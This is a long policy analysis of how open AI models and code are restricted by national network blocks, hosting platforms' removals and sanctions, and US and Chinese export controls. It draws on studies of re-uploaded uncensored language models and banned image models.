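Many developers suspected the government, according to Open Source For You's *How Censoring Open Source Coders In China Could Backfire* and TechRadar's *China's answer to GitHub is under fire for censorship*. Both rely on the same MIT Technology Review article, so they are not independent evidence. The government had a plausible motive. Feng notes that people in China had used GitHub to publish material on labour rights and Covid-19. Officials were unlikely to want similar material on a platform that a ministry supported.

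Developers feared that the review would discourage people from contributing. It is likely to deter small contributors most, because a company can wait for approval while someone sharing a weekend project may not bother. Gitee still had more than 10 million users by the end of 2022, so people kept signing up, but that figure doesn't show how much work developers kept off the site.

GitCode drew a different kind of complaint in 2024 by copying GitHub projects in bulk. Landian News' *CSDN's subsidiary, GitCode, is currently engaged in the mass migration* reported that GitCode also created pages for the projects' developers without their consent, and that CSDN replaced links to GitHub in its users' articles. A developer who goes by ssp97 publicly disowned the GitCode page under that name and refused to answer questions or complaints about its contents. Others objected that they could not claim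 their own projects without a Chinese phone number.

GitCode presents the copying as a service on its *About Us* page. It says it updates more than 2 million "accelerated" GitHub projects around the clock for people in China whose connections to GitHub are slow. Faster access does help them, and open-source licences generally allow copying, but the licences don't justify a page that looks as if the developer runs it. Someone who reports a fault there may wait for an answer from a developer who has never seen the page. GitCode could have offered the same faster downloads with clear labels and links to the originals.

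Copying also doesn't create a community. A critic of China's approach, quoted on a blog at St. Cloud State University, called code that moves to a site where nobody improves it "dead open source". That describes many of the copies well, but some projects are actively developed on these platforms. The database project openGauss, which Huawei started, moved its development from Gitee to GitCode and kept its old Gitee pages as a read-only mirror. Its contributors now report faults and propose changes on GitCode.

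### Publishing at home and abroad

Large Chinese laboratories use both domestic and foreign platforms. Alibaba frequently updates its Qwen models on Hugging Face as well as on ModelScope, according to Hugging Face's *The Future of the Global Open-Source AI Ecosystem* (2026). People in China can download the models from ModelScope without a VPN, while foreign users can get them from Hugging Face, for which they already have accounts and software. China's block on Hugging Face does little to stop large companies from publishing there, since they can legally use VPNs.

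Laboratories have good reason to make the extra effort. In February 2026 DeepSeek had more followers than any other organisation on Hugging Face, and Qwen came fourth. Alibaba, which develops Qwen, owns ModelScope, the largest Chinese alternative, yet about 2 billion of Qwen's more than 3 billion recorded downloads by August 2026 came from Hugging Face, an American site. ModelScope has an English version, and Liao quotes Alibaba's chairman as saying that it serves developers in 239 countries and regions, but that figure doesn't show how many developers use it in each.

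Users occasionally copy models in the other direction, from ModelScope to Hugging Face. RapidOCR, a set of models that read text in images, is based partly on work by Baidu, and its developers publish the files on ModelScope. In August 2026 a user copied all 302 files, about 3.6 gigabytes, to Hugging Face, which lets other services fetch the weights from there instead (DjB314, 2026, *RapidOCR model mirror*). The user checked each file against the SHA-256 fingerprint on ModelScope and promised to copy new releases as they appear.

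Volunteers in China do the same work for models from Hugging Face. At least some useful files now appear on ModelScope first, though one small example can't show how common this is. The copy was also made for convenience rather than because of a block, and it makes ModelScope less necessary for foreign users.

### Russia and Iran

Russia also has domestic code hosts. SberTech, part of the state-controlled bank Sber, runs GitVerse, and the software company Astra Group controls GitFlic. There are few public figures on their active use, so it is hard to say how far either has replaced GitHub. They show that a country can build such platforms without a lasting block on the foreign one, since most people in Russia could still reach GitHub in 2026. Fear of losing access later may be enough motivation, as it was for Gitee in 2020.

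Iran doesn't appear to have a platform anywhere near the size of Gitee, but it provides a rare test of what developers do when a foreign site lifts its restrictions. In 2019 GitHub restricted some services for users in several places, including Iran, and it lifted the Iranian restrictions in 2021. *The Impact of Sanctions on GitHub Developers and Activities* (Fan, Hovhannisyan and colleagues, 2024) examined about 156,000 user profiles and 41 million recorded actions from 2008 to 2022. Many affected developers found ways to keep working on GitHub, and after the restrictions ended, developers returned to it rather than withdrawing their work.

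The experience of Iranian developers with GitHub suggests that a restriction may not make people permanently loyal to domestic platforms. Developers in China might behave differently, because they have had more than three years to settle on a large domestic site that offers free computing power. But they also have colleagues and potential users on Hugging Face, as Iranian developers had on GitHub.

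### Whether the block caused the growth

The timing of ModelScope's growth after 2023 gives only weak support to the industrial-policy version of the friction argument, in which a block pushes users towards a domestic platform. ModelScope's user count doubled from 1 million to 2 million between April and July 2023, before the lasting block began in September. It then doubled about every eight months, on average, until mid-2025, and the next doubling took 16 months. Young platforms often slow down like this, and the earliest growth may partly reflect the intermittent block that began in May. The figures show no obvious jump in September 2023, but they are too sparse to rule one out.

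The number of models on ModelScope grew fastest much later, rising about twelvefold between July 2024 and mid-2025. The number on Hugging Face rose less than threefold between July 2024 and the end of 2025, so the general boom in open models can explain only part of ModelScope's growth. Chinese models also improved greatly in this period. *The ATOM Report* identifies the release of Qwen 2.5 in September 2024 as a turning point, and DeepSeek's R1 followed in January 2025. Once the models people wanted to adapt came from China, a Chinese site was a natural place to publish the adapted versions.

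Alibaba also had commercial reasons to build ModelScope. It sells cloud computing, and people who find a model on ModelScope may later pay to run it on Alibaba's servers. Hugging Face describes open models as part of Alibaba's strategy for its cloud services and chips. Building the site would have made commercial sense without a block, and its launch in 2022 suggests that Alibaba thought so too.

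State support for open source goes back further. OSW's *Open code, closed system* (2025), a commentary from a Polish think tank, dates the Communist Party leadership's interest to 2015 and attributes it to a wish to depend less on American technology. American restrictions on advanced chips strengthened that wish. Jin and colleagues counted forks, the copies that developers make of a code project to build on it. Around major American policy events, weekly forks per project rose by 0.143 for language-model projects associated with China, but by only 0.012 for those associated with the United States. The forks were on GitHub, so the developers turned to open models without leaving the foreign platform. The United States also tightened its chip controls in October 2023, about five weeks after the lasting block on Hugging Face began, so the effects of the two are hard to separate.

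Slow international connections would also have helped domestic platforms. GitCode advertises faster access to projects on GitHub, which China does not permanently block. A 28-gigabyte model takes much longer to download over a poor international connection than a few pages of code, so many people would probably have preferred a nearby server even if Hugging Face had remained accessible.

The block probably added users to ModelScope, especially beginners without a VPN, who found it the easiest site to reach. It is much less likely to explain why Alibaba built the site or why Chinese laboratories had so much to publish on it. A comparison with Hong Kong, where Hugging Face is not blocked, could help estimate the block's effect, as Roberts's comparison did for Twitter. If developers there used ModelScope almost as much as those on the mainland, the block would explain little of its popularity.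 A large difference would be harder to interpret, because Hong Kong also has faster connections to the rest of the world.

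## Restrictions carried out by the hosting platforms

Unlike China's network filters, Hugging Face can see which model a visitor requests and, if the visitor is logged in, which account made the request. A host can therefore withdraw one model and leave millions of others available, or block users in one country and serve everyone else. But it cannot remove copies that people have already downloaded or posted on other sites.

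### What a host can see and change

Removing a model is the most drastic restriction a host can impose. Hugging Face also lets a model's makers require users to accept a licence and share their contact details before downloading, as Gorwa and Veale describe. A host can also leave a model's files up but disable the one-click demonstration, as Hugging Face first proposed for GPT-4chan.

To block users in a particular country, a host has to work out where its users are. GitHub uses several kinds of evidence, including internet addresses and payment history, but not nationality. A VPN changes a user's apparent address but doesn't erase earlier payments made from a sanctioned region such as Crimea. These methods can also restrict users by mistake. GitHub warns that travel in a sanctioned region may affect an account until the user leaves, and it has an appeals process for mistakes.

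A host has the most power over material that nobody else has copied. If the only copy of an unpublished model is in a private folder on the site, the host can lock the developer out of the model.

### GitHub's limits under American sanctions

US sanctions generally bar American companies from doing business with anyone in certain countries and regions. On 28 July 2019 Nat Friedman, then GitHub's chief executive, announced restrictions on private repositories and paid accounts in Iran, Syria and Crimea (posts quoted in GeekWire). A repository is a project's folder, and only invited people can open a private one. Public repositories stayed open everywhere. In *Global software collaboration in the face of sanctions* (2019), GitHub told users who had lost a private repository that they could regain access by making it public.

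The option to make a private repository public was of little use to anyone with trade secrets. Under GitHub's current rules, which keep the limits in some regions, affected users can't download or delete the contents of a restricted private repository, and they can't reverse a decision to make one public. Programmers usually keep a full copy of a project on their own computers, so many probably lost a shared workspace but not the code. The limits had little effect on open AI models and programs, because their developers publish them in public repositories.

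GitHub's restrictions in Iran lasted about a year and a half. In *Advancing developer freedom* (5 January 2021), GitHub said it had obtained a US licence to offer all its free and paid services there. Payment companies may still refuse money from Iran, and GitHub still excludes some officials and people on sanctions lists.

Syrians waited longer for GitHub's private and paid services. On 23 May 2025 the US Treasury issued a general licence that effectively let technology companies serve Syrians, according to the digital-rights group EFF. GitHub later reopened these services across Syria. EFF writes that Syrian developers had been unable to access GitHub repositories, but GitHub says the public ones were always available to them. The table shows how GitHub's limits have changed.

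| Region | Limits in 2019 | Position since |
|---|---|---|
| Iran | No private repositories or paid accounts | All services available from January 2021 under a US licence |
| Syria | Same as Iran | Private and paid services reopened after the US eased sanctions |
| Crimea | Same as Iran | Limits remain, and now also apply in the separatist areas of Donetsk and Luhansk |
| Cuba | Same as Iran | Free and paid services generally available |
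| North Korea | Same as Iran | No service |

Fan and colleagues found that many developers under these sanctions kept working on GitHub. This may be partly because its public projects stayed open to most of them. The sanctions hindered private and commercial work more than they hindered access to published code.

### Docker Hub in Russia

Docker Hub's restriction in Russia was broader, because it stopped people from downloading public material. On 30 May 2024, Russian programmers began to get an error message when they requested container images. Users from Khimki, St Petersburg and Barnaul in Siberia reported it in *Docker.hub is not accessible from Russia*, a thread on Docker's forum. The message cited US export controls and listed Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Crimea, Sudan and Syria as blocked, but not Russia. It referred anyone outside those places to a contact form, which at least one Russian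 user couldn't open either.

It is unclear whether Docker meant to cut off Russia. In 2022 the company said it would not do business with Russian firms and stopped selling subscriptions there, but its free service kept running. According to The Record's *Developer platform Docker Hub suspends services in Russia*, Docker had not answered a request for comment. The Record could not verify a Russian lawyer's suggestion that the block was linked to a proposed American rule on cloud services. An error in how Docker located its users would also explain why the block began without notice and why its message did not mention Russia.

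The Russian hosting company Reg.ru says Docker Hub later restored access, but it gives no date or reason and warns that another block is possible. Reg.ru set up a relay that programmers can use by adding its address to Docker's settings. The relay works much like the mirrors in China, but a platform can detect it by the number of requests from one address, so relying on it is risky if the platform is determined to exclude a country.

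GitHub's rules bar it from selling Copilot, its AI coding assistant, in Russia without authorisation, but they don't list Russia among the places where it limits the website.

### Sanctions at Hugging Face and Civitai's withdrawal from Britain

Hugging Face is also an American company, but its practice in sanctioned countries is less clear than GitHub's. ConductAtlas, which publishes automated summaries of companies' terms, lists a clause that makes Hugging Face's services subject to export control laws. It adds that users in certain countries, which it doesn't name, may be legally barred from using them. The clause doesn't show whether Hugging Face actually blocks visitors from countries such as Iran or Cuba, or whether it treats public and private models differently. A developer in Iran can't safely assume that the licence the US government issued to GitHub also covers Hugging Face.

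In July 2025 Civitai, a site for image-generation models, began blocking visitors from the United Kingdom rather than comply with the Online Safety Act. The act requires sites to assess and reduce the risk of illegal content and to keep children away from pornography. It applies to foreign sites with British users, and fines can reach £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue, whichever is higher. A small company may well find it cheaper to block British users than to comply.

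Visitors in Britain lost access to Civitai without the government having to filter anyone's connection. Like a network block, this cut them off from the site's harmless models as well as its pornographic ones. Civitai could have removed or age-restricted some models and kept the rest available, but this would have required the checks it wanted to avoid.

How British users responded is much less clear. Some could have used a VPN, since Civitai left its files online for other countries. Others could have looked elsewhere, since *Monet* (Wang, Xu and Lin, 2026) found that several sites copy Civitai's models. The existence of these options does not show how many people used them or how many gave up.

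### The Xi Jinping voice models

In 2022 and 2023, Hugging Face took down individual models related to China's president, Xi Jinping. One removed in 2023, "XiJinPing_Singing", apparently let users generate audio of Xi singing. Another had a name that referred to Winnie-the-Pooh, a mocking nickname for Xi.

The company based its decision on the licence of a piece of open software that the models used. The licence forbids political activities, and Hugging Face's content policy restricts anything that violates an applicable licence. A co-founder also cited the site's rule against impersonating people without their consent, according to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Removes Singing AI Models of Xi Jinping*. But 404 Media found that similar models of Joe Biden's voice were still online. This looks like selective enforcement, though a site that mostly acts on complaints will treat similar models differently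 if only some attract complaints.

Nobody outside Hugging Face knows for certain who complained. The company published a partly redacted request dated 22 August 2023. After press coverage, it revealed more of the text and attributed the request to the rights holder. Gorwa and Veale could not establish whether Chinese officials had applied pressure, and Hugging Face published no request for the Winnie-the-Pooh model.

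In 2021 an industry association in Beijing asked GitHub to remove programs that imitated Xi Jinping's voice, saying they broke Chinese law. Gorwa and Veale found many still accessible from European internet addresses, so GitHub apparently declined to remove them worldwide.

Hugging Face's removal of the model applied to users everywhere. China's lasting block of the site began within weeks of the request, so most of the people who lost access to the model were outside China. Removal by a host can therefore apply one country's rules to people its own filters cannot reach. Licences could extend those rules further. Baichuan 2, a Chinese language model on Hugging Face, has a licence that requires users to obey Chinese law. If the company enforced that literally, it could remove an adaptation made in Berlin for something that is legal in Germany.

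Such removals were rare at the time. In November 2023, Hugging Face hosted hundreds of thousands of models, and its public list of outside requests had ten entries.

### Re-uploads of uncensored language models

Removing a model from one account achieves little if other accounts have already copied it. In September 2026, 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* examined how common such copies are among language models stripped of the safeguards that make them refuse dangerous requests. Its researchers searched Hugging Face for keywords in several languages and went through everything that 15 prolific accounts had published. They found 17,727 candidates from January 2024 to early March 2026.

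GPT-5, an OpenAI model, then sorted the candidates and rejected about 30% as irrelevant. Of the 12,360 repositories that remained, 3,471 contained original uncensored models and 8,164 contained compressed versions that were easier to run, an average of 2.4 for each original. The rest were mixtures of several models or datasets.

The study found at least 1,055 people who make these models and 1,011 who repackage them. Only 24% of the makers did both, so deleting a maker's account usually leaves the repackaged versions online. 10a Labs concludes that removal at this level "does not meaningfully reduce availability".

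That is plausible for popular models, but an average of 2.4 doesn't mean every model has a copy. One maker's 192 originals account for about 1,800 of the compressed versions, or more than nine each. Without that maker, the average falls to 1.9, and some of the remaining originals may have no copies. If a host removes an original without copies, the model could disappear from public view.

All 8,164 compressed versions are on Hugging Face, so one company can delete them even though they belong to different accounts. The one-copy argument relies on holders who decide independently, but Hugging Face can decide for all of these accounts. Three accounts produced 52% of the versions, and removing those accounts would cut the average from 2.4 versions per original to about 1.1. The researchers similarly call repackaging the narrowest point in the system. Removing the accounts might not have a lasting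 effect, since repackaging is partly automated and its operators could open new accounts or move to another site.

After the researchers had collected their data, an account with 936 compressed versions of models disappeared from Hugging Face. They write that copies survive elsewhere, but they do not describe searching for them after the removal. Tracking the models for a few months would have shown how many were still available and how long replacements took to appear.

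The study has other limits. Nobody checked GPT-5's classifications against human judgements, so the error rate is unknown. The study counts repositories rather than distinct sets of weights. Its counts also leave out ModelScope, Gitee and private copies, so they probably understate how widely the models have spread.

### Copies of banned image models

The other September 2026 study, *Monet*, covers several sites, so it is a better test of whether one host's ban works. Wang and colleagues searched eight sites for image models that advertise harmful uses, with data up to May 2026. They counted a use as harmful if at least one of seven major sites prohibits or restricts it, so many of the models were allowed on the site that hosted them. The uses range from sexual depictions of minors to imitations of copyrighted cartoon characters.

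The researchers searched with 99 terms, used GPT-5 to classify the results, and found 23,947 models. Two experts checked a random sample of 500 and judged the classification of harmful uses 90% accurate. The researchers counted separate versions of a model, and copies on different sites, as separate models. They also missed models whose purpose was hidden, so the true number is probably higher.

About 41% of the entries in the study (9,760) were copies that a site had taken from elsewhere. Most of these, 8,318, were on CivArchive, which began as a way to preserve models removed from Civitai and other sites. CivArchive publishes no content rules, and all of its entries come from other sites. On the other seven sites, only 9% of entries were labelled as copies.

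Some developers also spread their own models by linking to copies on other sites. About 9% of the entries had such links, so visitors could still find a model after one site removed it. Four other developers tried to prevent copying by filling the descriptions of 12 models with politically sensitive Chinese phrases. If somebody re-uploaded one of these models with its description to a strictly moderated site, the phrases might cause that site to delete it.

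The best evidence that banned models survive is 997 CivArchive entries for models that Civitai had removed but people could still get through the archive. They make up 12% of CivArchive's entries in the study, or 4% of the whole sample. Calculating the survival rate of banned models would require knowing how many Civitai had banned in total, including those that nobody saved. The rate would be about 91% if Civitai had banned 1,100 models, but about 10% if it had banned 10,000.

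On 23 April 2025, Civitai tightened its content rules. The next day, a large number of its models appeared on CivArchive. They made up nearly half of all the harmful models that the study dates to that month. A surge on a single day looks more like bulk copying by archivists than thousands of developers deciding to move. Developers also kept publishing on Civitai, with 451 new harmful models in April and 446 in May. The researchers, however, call the surge a migration and suggest that the new rules influenced developers' choice of site.

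CivArchive mostly provides descriptions and links, and it stores its archived files mainly on Hugging Face. The researchers traced 3,820 files to 942 Hugging Face repositories, which belonged to only 424 accounts. About 80% of the repositories had no description or an empty one, so moderators and users who might report them have little information about what they contain. Some models that another company removed therefore remain available because Hugging Face hasn't noticed them. If Hugging Face found and deleted these files, many of CivArchive's links would stop working, but people who had already downloaded the models would still have them.

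Wang and colleagues propose that sites share the hashes of banned models so that each can find the copies it hosts. This would work well for exact copies in an archive but would miss most of the compressed language models that 10a Labs counted, because compression changes the hash. Moderators would have to recognise those models by their names or descriptions, and some uploaders already misspell sensitive words to avoid detection.

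### How removal affects use

The clearest effect of removing a model is that it becomes harder to find. Its page, its place in search results and the discussion around it disappear from the site where most people would look. Users who don't know about an archive may conclude that the model no longer exists.

Removing a model also makes it less convenient to use, which may matter more than how many copies survive. 10a Labs found 1,643 projects on GitHub that use or recommend uncensored language models. The instructions for 43% of them mentioned Ollama, a program that installs models with a single command, while 14% mentioned direct downloads from Hugging Face. One family of models was used in 30% of the projects, and the researchers attribute this mainly to its inclusion in Ollama's own catalogue. Use of the image models was similarly concentrated. Wang and colleagues found 1,102 GitHub projects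 that use them, but these relied on only 216 of the 23,947 models.

Developers evidently choose from the small share of models that are easy to install. If Ollama dropped a model from its catalogue, many of them would probably switch to another, even if the original were available elsewhere. These figures can't prove this, because easily installed models may also be popular for their quality. A removal has less effect if a company elsewhere runs the model for its customers. Two such companies offered 3,930 of the image models in Wang and colleagues' study, which people could use without downloading anything. But these companies are also hosts, and can withdraw a model from all their customers at once.

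Hosting platforms have the least control over whether a model survives. If only a few dozen people have downloaded a model, it may well disappear when its page is removed, especially if nobody has repackaged it. A popular model will almost certainly survive, because copies remain on private disks and on sites with different rules. The host can still make it harder to find and install, which will deter casual users but not people who already have the file.

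## Export controls by the country where a model is made

The government of the country where a developer works can require permission before a model's weights go abroad, whereas hosting platforms can act only after the developer has uploaded the model. This is usually the only stage when a single decision can keep an open-weight model from everyone outside the country. The United States and China have both set rules on which models need permission, but they treat online services and published files very differently.

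### How an export control applies to weights

Customs officers help enforce export controls on physical goods and can stop a shipment at a port. Export controls also cover technology, roughly the information needed to make or use something, which an exporter can send by email. Governments can't inspect every email, so they require exporters to get a licence first and punish those who don't.

Export controls suit model weights fairly well while the developer keeps them private. If an American company copies a controlled model's weights from a server in California to a customer's server in Dubai, that is an export. American rules also count giving controlled technology to a foreign citizen inside the United States as an export, which lawyers call a "deemed export". In both cases officials can ask who will receive the technology and what they want it for.

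Remote use is harder to classify. When a customer in Dubai types a question and a server in California sends back an answer, the weights haven't moved. If a government counts this as an export, it can control every foreign use of a closed model. If it doesn't, it can control only the copying of weights abroad, which companies rarely do.

An open release has no particular recipient. A developer who posts weights on Hugging Face offers them to people in almost every country at once. A state could treat the upload as an export to the whole world and require a licence, but the developer would have to apply before uploading.

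### Why published files are usually exempt

American export rules do not cover most technology and software that is already public, such as books in a library, papers from an open conference and files on a website that anyone can visit. One reason is that requiring an American company to get a licence before emailing a model to a buyer in Dubai protects nobody if the buyer can download the same file from a public site. The exemption also lets scientists publish their work and teach foreign students without asking the government each time. Free speech is a further reason for it.

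A state can keep export controls on a file even after someone has posted it online, as the United States does with some computer files for making guns. A similar rule for model weights would let prosecutors charge an American who re-uploaded a banned model, but it would do little about copies abroad.

The exemption leaves governments little time to control an open model. Many large models download in well under an hour over a fast connection, so a government that reacts within an hour of release could already be too late. A developer can gain time by sharing the weights only with approved users. A licence rule can still apply if the developer checks each applicant, because every transfer then has a known recipient. If approval is a formality, the model is public in practice, whatever its legal status.

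### What the United States controlled

The American export rule of January 2025, known as the AI Diffusion Rule, covered only the most capable closed models. According to Caixin Global (2025), it applied to weights that a company anywhere in the world had developed with American chips. A firm in Singapore that trained a closed model on Nvidia processors could therefore have needed American permission to sell the weights.

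Caixin Global explains that officials exempted open models because they thought the economic and social benefits outweighed the potential threats. As a result, a company would have needed a licence to send its weights to one foreign customer, but not to publish them for everyone. This probably wouldn't have caused many releases, since few companies would give away a valuable model to avoid applying for a licence. The exemption shows that the rule was not an attempt to stop the spread of open models. We therefore can't use the rule to judge whether such an attempt would work, especially since the government dropped it before companies had to comply with most of it.

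The Commerce Department's June 2026 order to Anthropic was much broader in one respect, because it required a licence for any foreign person's access to two closed Claude models. Even a French researcher in Boston would have needed a licence to ask either model a question. The order thus treated use of a hosted model as an export, and Khawam writes that the legal basis for this is in question.

Both models were already on the market when the order led Anthropic to switch them off, so the government did not have to act before release. It could interrupt access because the weights were still on machines that Anthropic controlled, and it could allow access again just as easily. The episode is good evidence that the country where a closed model is made can control it after release, but it is not evidence that the country could do the same with an open model.

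### China's draft list

China already has a catalogue of technologies whose export it prohibits or restricts. According to CSET, a Georgetown University research centre that translates the catalogue, companies may not export prohibited technologies under any circumstances. They can export restricted technologies after a review described in other laws. A revision in July 2025 added technologies for making lithium-ion batteries.

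Chinese regulators next turned to AI models. They spent part of the summer of 2026 consulting companies, including Alibaba, ByteDance and the model developer Zhipu, about limits on the transfer of advanced technology abroad, according to Trivium China's *China is still mulling model controls* (2026). The consultations led to Announcement No. 48, which the Ministry of Commerce (商务部, 2026) and the science ministry issued on 16 October. It opened a draft addition to the catalogue for public comment until 15 November and, with immediate effect, required the registration of certain exports.

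The draft adds 40 technologies, 23 in AI and the rest in biomedicine and solar power. Of the 40, it would prohibit the export of 14 and restrict the export of 26. According to Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026), the prohibited group includes the core technologies of large models trained on the state's most sensitive data, and of AI agents that serve national defence or core government work. It also includes technology that uses AI to generate and mutate malicious code. AI-assisted methods for finding software vulnerabilities would only be restricted.

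For large models, the draft's annex sets three alternative thresholds: 10^26 operations of training compute, 2 trillion parameters, or a place in the global top ten. The first is the same figure that the American rule used, but the second can catch models that the first would miss. A common rule of thumb puts training compute at six operations for each parameter that the model uses on each token, or fragment of text, in its training data. A model that uses all of its 400 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens would need:

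6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25 operations

That is about a third of the compute threshold. Many recent models use only a small share of their parameters on each token, so they take less compute to train. A model with 2 trillion parameters that used 50 billion of them on each token would need only 9 × 10^24 operations to train on 30 trillion tokens. It would be far below the compute threshold but would still meet the size threshold.

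Few open models reach the size threshold. The largest that *Four weeks of open weights* tracked was less than half that size, though Moonshot's Kimi K3, with 2.8 trillion parameters, is above the threshold. A developer could also stay below it by building a model with 1.9 trillion parameters, which might be almost as good.

The top-ten threshold is harder to avoid in this way, but harder to apply. A model's rank depends on which tests people use, and a developer may not know it before release. A competitor's new model could also push the developer's model out of the top ten a week after release. This threshold probably matters most for open releases, because a Chinese model can be among the world's best without having 2 trillion parameters.

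The ministry told reporters that it expects to remove technologies from the catalogue once they are no longer advanced. Its answers appear in full in 证券时报's *《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》拟修订，增列三大领域40项技术* ("Catalogue of prohibited and restricted technology exports to be revised, adding 40 technologies in three fields"). If the ministry does remove them, the control would delay the export of the newest models rather than permanently block it.

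### Online services and transfers of the model

In all these cases, the ministry's test is whether restricted technology leaves China. Foreigners who use a Chinese model through a website, an app or an application programming interface (API), which connects their own software to the model, don't receive the model itself, so the draft would not apply to them. Installing the same model on servers abroad would count as an export. The table is based on the ministry's answers, as Xinhua reported them.

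| How a restricted Chinese model reaches foreigners | Position under the draft |
|---|---|
| Website, app, API or other online service | Not covered |
| Lightweight version on the user's own device | Not covered |
| Installation on the Chinese company's own cloud abroad | Covered, but can qualify for an automatic licence |
| Other installation on servers abroad | Covered |
| Open release | Qualifies for an automatic licence or similar treatment |
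| Technology already public through open source or academic papers | Not covered |

China's draft and the American directive of June 2026 take opposite positions on online services. Foreigners could have kept using Claude under China's test, because Anthropic's weights stayed on its own machines. Both positions make some sense. American officials were worried about what foreigners could do with the model's answers. China seems more concerned with keeping the underlying technology, and an online service can be switched off later if relations get worse.

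AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) describes the draft as a move in China's competition with the United States. The ministry denies aiming at any particular country, but it offers easier treatment for exports that support cooperation between members of the World AI Cooperation Organization, so it does intend to favour some recipients. It can favour them when a company installs a model for a known customer, but an open release gives an American company and a ministry in a friendly country the same file.

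The exception for lightweight versions on users' devices is also hard to reconcile with a strict limit on transfers. A phone or laptop that runs a model offline must store its weights, and a skilled owner might be able to extract them. A compressed copy of a restricted model usually keeps much of the original's ability, although the ministry may consider lightweight versions too weak to matter. The exception's effect will therefore depend heavily on what counts as lightweight.

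### Whether a first open release is an export

The draft excludes technology that is already public, which should include Kimi K3, since Moonshot released its weights three months before the announcement. The exclusion doesn't settle what happens to the next model of that size, because it won't be public until somebody releases it.

The ministry's answers largely settle whether an open release counts as an export. The ministry lists open-sourcing AI technology among the technology exports that would receive automatic licences or similar treatment, and promises that companies could basically export as soon as they declare. An open release wouldn't need a licence if it weren't an export, so the most natural reading is that the first release of a restricted model is an export, which the state intends to allow, and that later copies are exempt because the model is then public.

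This may not be final, because the answers explain a draft that the ministries can change. The phrase about automatic licences and similar treatment could also allow something lighter than a licence, perhaps only a notice. It is unclear whether the promise helps with technologies in the prohibited group, since companies cannot export those at all. For example, a developer that had trained a model on the state's most sensitive data would be unlikely to get an automatic licence to publish it.

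Even if officials approved every application, the Chinese authorities would learn from the declarations which open models were about to come out. At present, they may first learn of a new model when it appears on Hugging Face, just as a foreign government may. They could also make the procedure stricter later, for example by no longer granting licences automatically to models above a certain size. The American rule of January 2025 created no similar procedure for open models.

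A company could publish a model's weights and still need a licence to teach a foreign partner how to make one. 财联社's *DeepSeek、MiniMax完成AI模型出海登记* (2026) ("DeepSeek and MiniMax complete registration to take AI models abroad") reports that the 23 AI technologies include methods for training large models. Weights reveal little about those methods, such as how a developer prepared the data or kept thousands of processors working together.

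The place of release could also matter. A Chinese company that uploads its weights to Hugging Face sends them to an American company's servers, which looks like a transfer out of China. If it uploads them to ModelScope, the file may stay on a server in China until someone abroad downloads it. Under a strict reading of the test, this upload could also be an export, because the company knows that people abroad use the site. If a rule covered only Hugging Face, companies could easily avoid it by uploading to ModelScope instead.

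### The registration duty and the first companies to use it

The registration duty applies from 16 October 2026 until the revised catalogue takes effect. Companies must register on the ministry's website before exporting a technology on the draft list, even if the export had already begun. This applies when they transfer ownership of the technology abroad, license it for use abroad, or come under foreign ownership or control. The ministry can add other cases by notice. Each company has to judge for itself whether its technology is on the list.

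The form has fields for the recipient, country, purpose and expected value of the export. These suit a contract with a foreign customer much better than an open release, which has no fixed recipient or price. However, an open-weight model comes with a licence that lets people abroad use it, so a cautious lawyer could decide that the duty to register foreign licensing applies.

DeepSeek and another Chinese developer, MiniMax, apparently registered as a precaution. Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account linked to the state broadcaster CCTV, reported both registrations within a week of the announcement. According to 财联社, MiniMax's registration covers some recent and forthcoming models, both for open release and for licensing to foreign customers. This is the best evidence that the new system applies in practice to open releases.

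It is weaker evidence about what the law requires. A company may register a release that doesn't need it because registering is less trouble than a dispute with the ministry. It is also unclear whether either company had a model above the thresholds. The account's report also served to reassure foreign customers who were worried about the new rules. *DeepSeek and MiniMax clear China AI export controls for overseas use* (Stan, 2026) quotes its assurance that AI companies can carry on with their business "as usual".

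AsiaOne's *China's DeepSeek, MiniMax win approval for AI global use* (2026) describes the outcome as state approval, but Announcement No. 48 requires only registration and doesn't mention a decision by officials. If the state is only keeping a register, it has not yet refused anyone. The news also changed little for most foreign users. ChinaTechNews.com's *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026) points out that people around the world were already using DeepSeek's models.

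Some in the industry welcomed the change. The founder of a start-up that sells to foreign businesses told 财联社 that small companies used to guess at the legal limits and often held back as a result. A clear procedure could therefore increase exports. This is plausible for commercial contracts, but less so for open releases, which Chinese companies were already making in large numbers without such a procedure. Registration may also be a greater burden for individual developers and university groups than for DeepSeek, though few of them could train a model that meets the thresholds.

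Open releases continued. Zhipu, one of the companies regulators had consulted in July, released the weights of its GLM-5.3 model in October. The release alone doesn't show whether Zhipu registered the model or decided that the duty to register didn't apply.

On 2 November, China Briefing's *China Technology Export Controls* (2026) described the controls as proposed. The comment period ended on 15 November, and the ministries do not appear to have published a final catalogue by early December. Until they do, the registration duty is the only part of the controls in force. The first real test of the system would be a refusal to let a company publish a particular model, and no such refusal is publicly known.

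### China's "reverse great firewall"

The Chinese state could still try to keep foreigners from downloading a model that was already on a Chinese site. Chinese government bodies already limit foreign access to their own websites, a practice Brussee (2026) studied in *Conceptualizing the reverse great firewall*. The practice is the reverse of the original firewall because it keeps Chinese information from people abroad, rather than foreign information from people in China.

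In November 2025 Brussee tried to open all 13,508 official Chinese government websites from Shanghai and from 13 places outside mainland China. The requests went through residential proxies, which are home connections that make a test look like a visit from a local user. Each site got three attempts of up to 15 seconds, each through a different connection. The Shanghai results served as a baseline, because sites that failed there too were probably broken or had detected the test.

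The share of the sites that opened normally was 91.3% from Shanghai, 66.4% from Hong Kong and 64.9% from Taiwan. Elsewhere it ranged from 46.7% in the Netherlands to 49.7% in South Africa. Brussee found explicit geo-blocking on roughly 10% of the sites, or about 1,350, which explains at most about a quarter of the gap between Shanghai and places like South Africa. Most of the other failures were timeouts.

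Brussee traced one of these slow requests from the Netherlands to a provincial department in Shaanxi. It reached China quickly, then passed back and forth between machines inside the country until it failed. The failure looks like a result of poor infrastructure rather than policy. The original firewall can also cause time-outs, though, so some time-outs may still be deliberate.

In the most common type of explicit block, the website's server refused requests from foreign IP addresses. Other sites gave their IP address only to DNS servers in China, so a foreign browser couldn't find them. The city of Shaoyang used a content delivery network that sent foreign visitors to a machine in Europe, which returned an error. A request that Brussee sent from abroad directly to the machines serving Chinese visitors also failed, so a simple routing mistake is unlikely.

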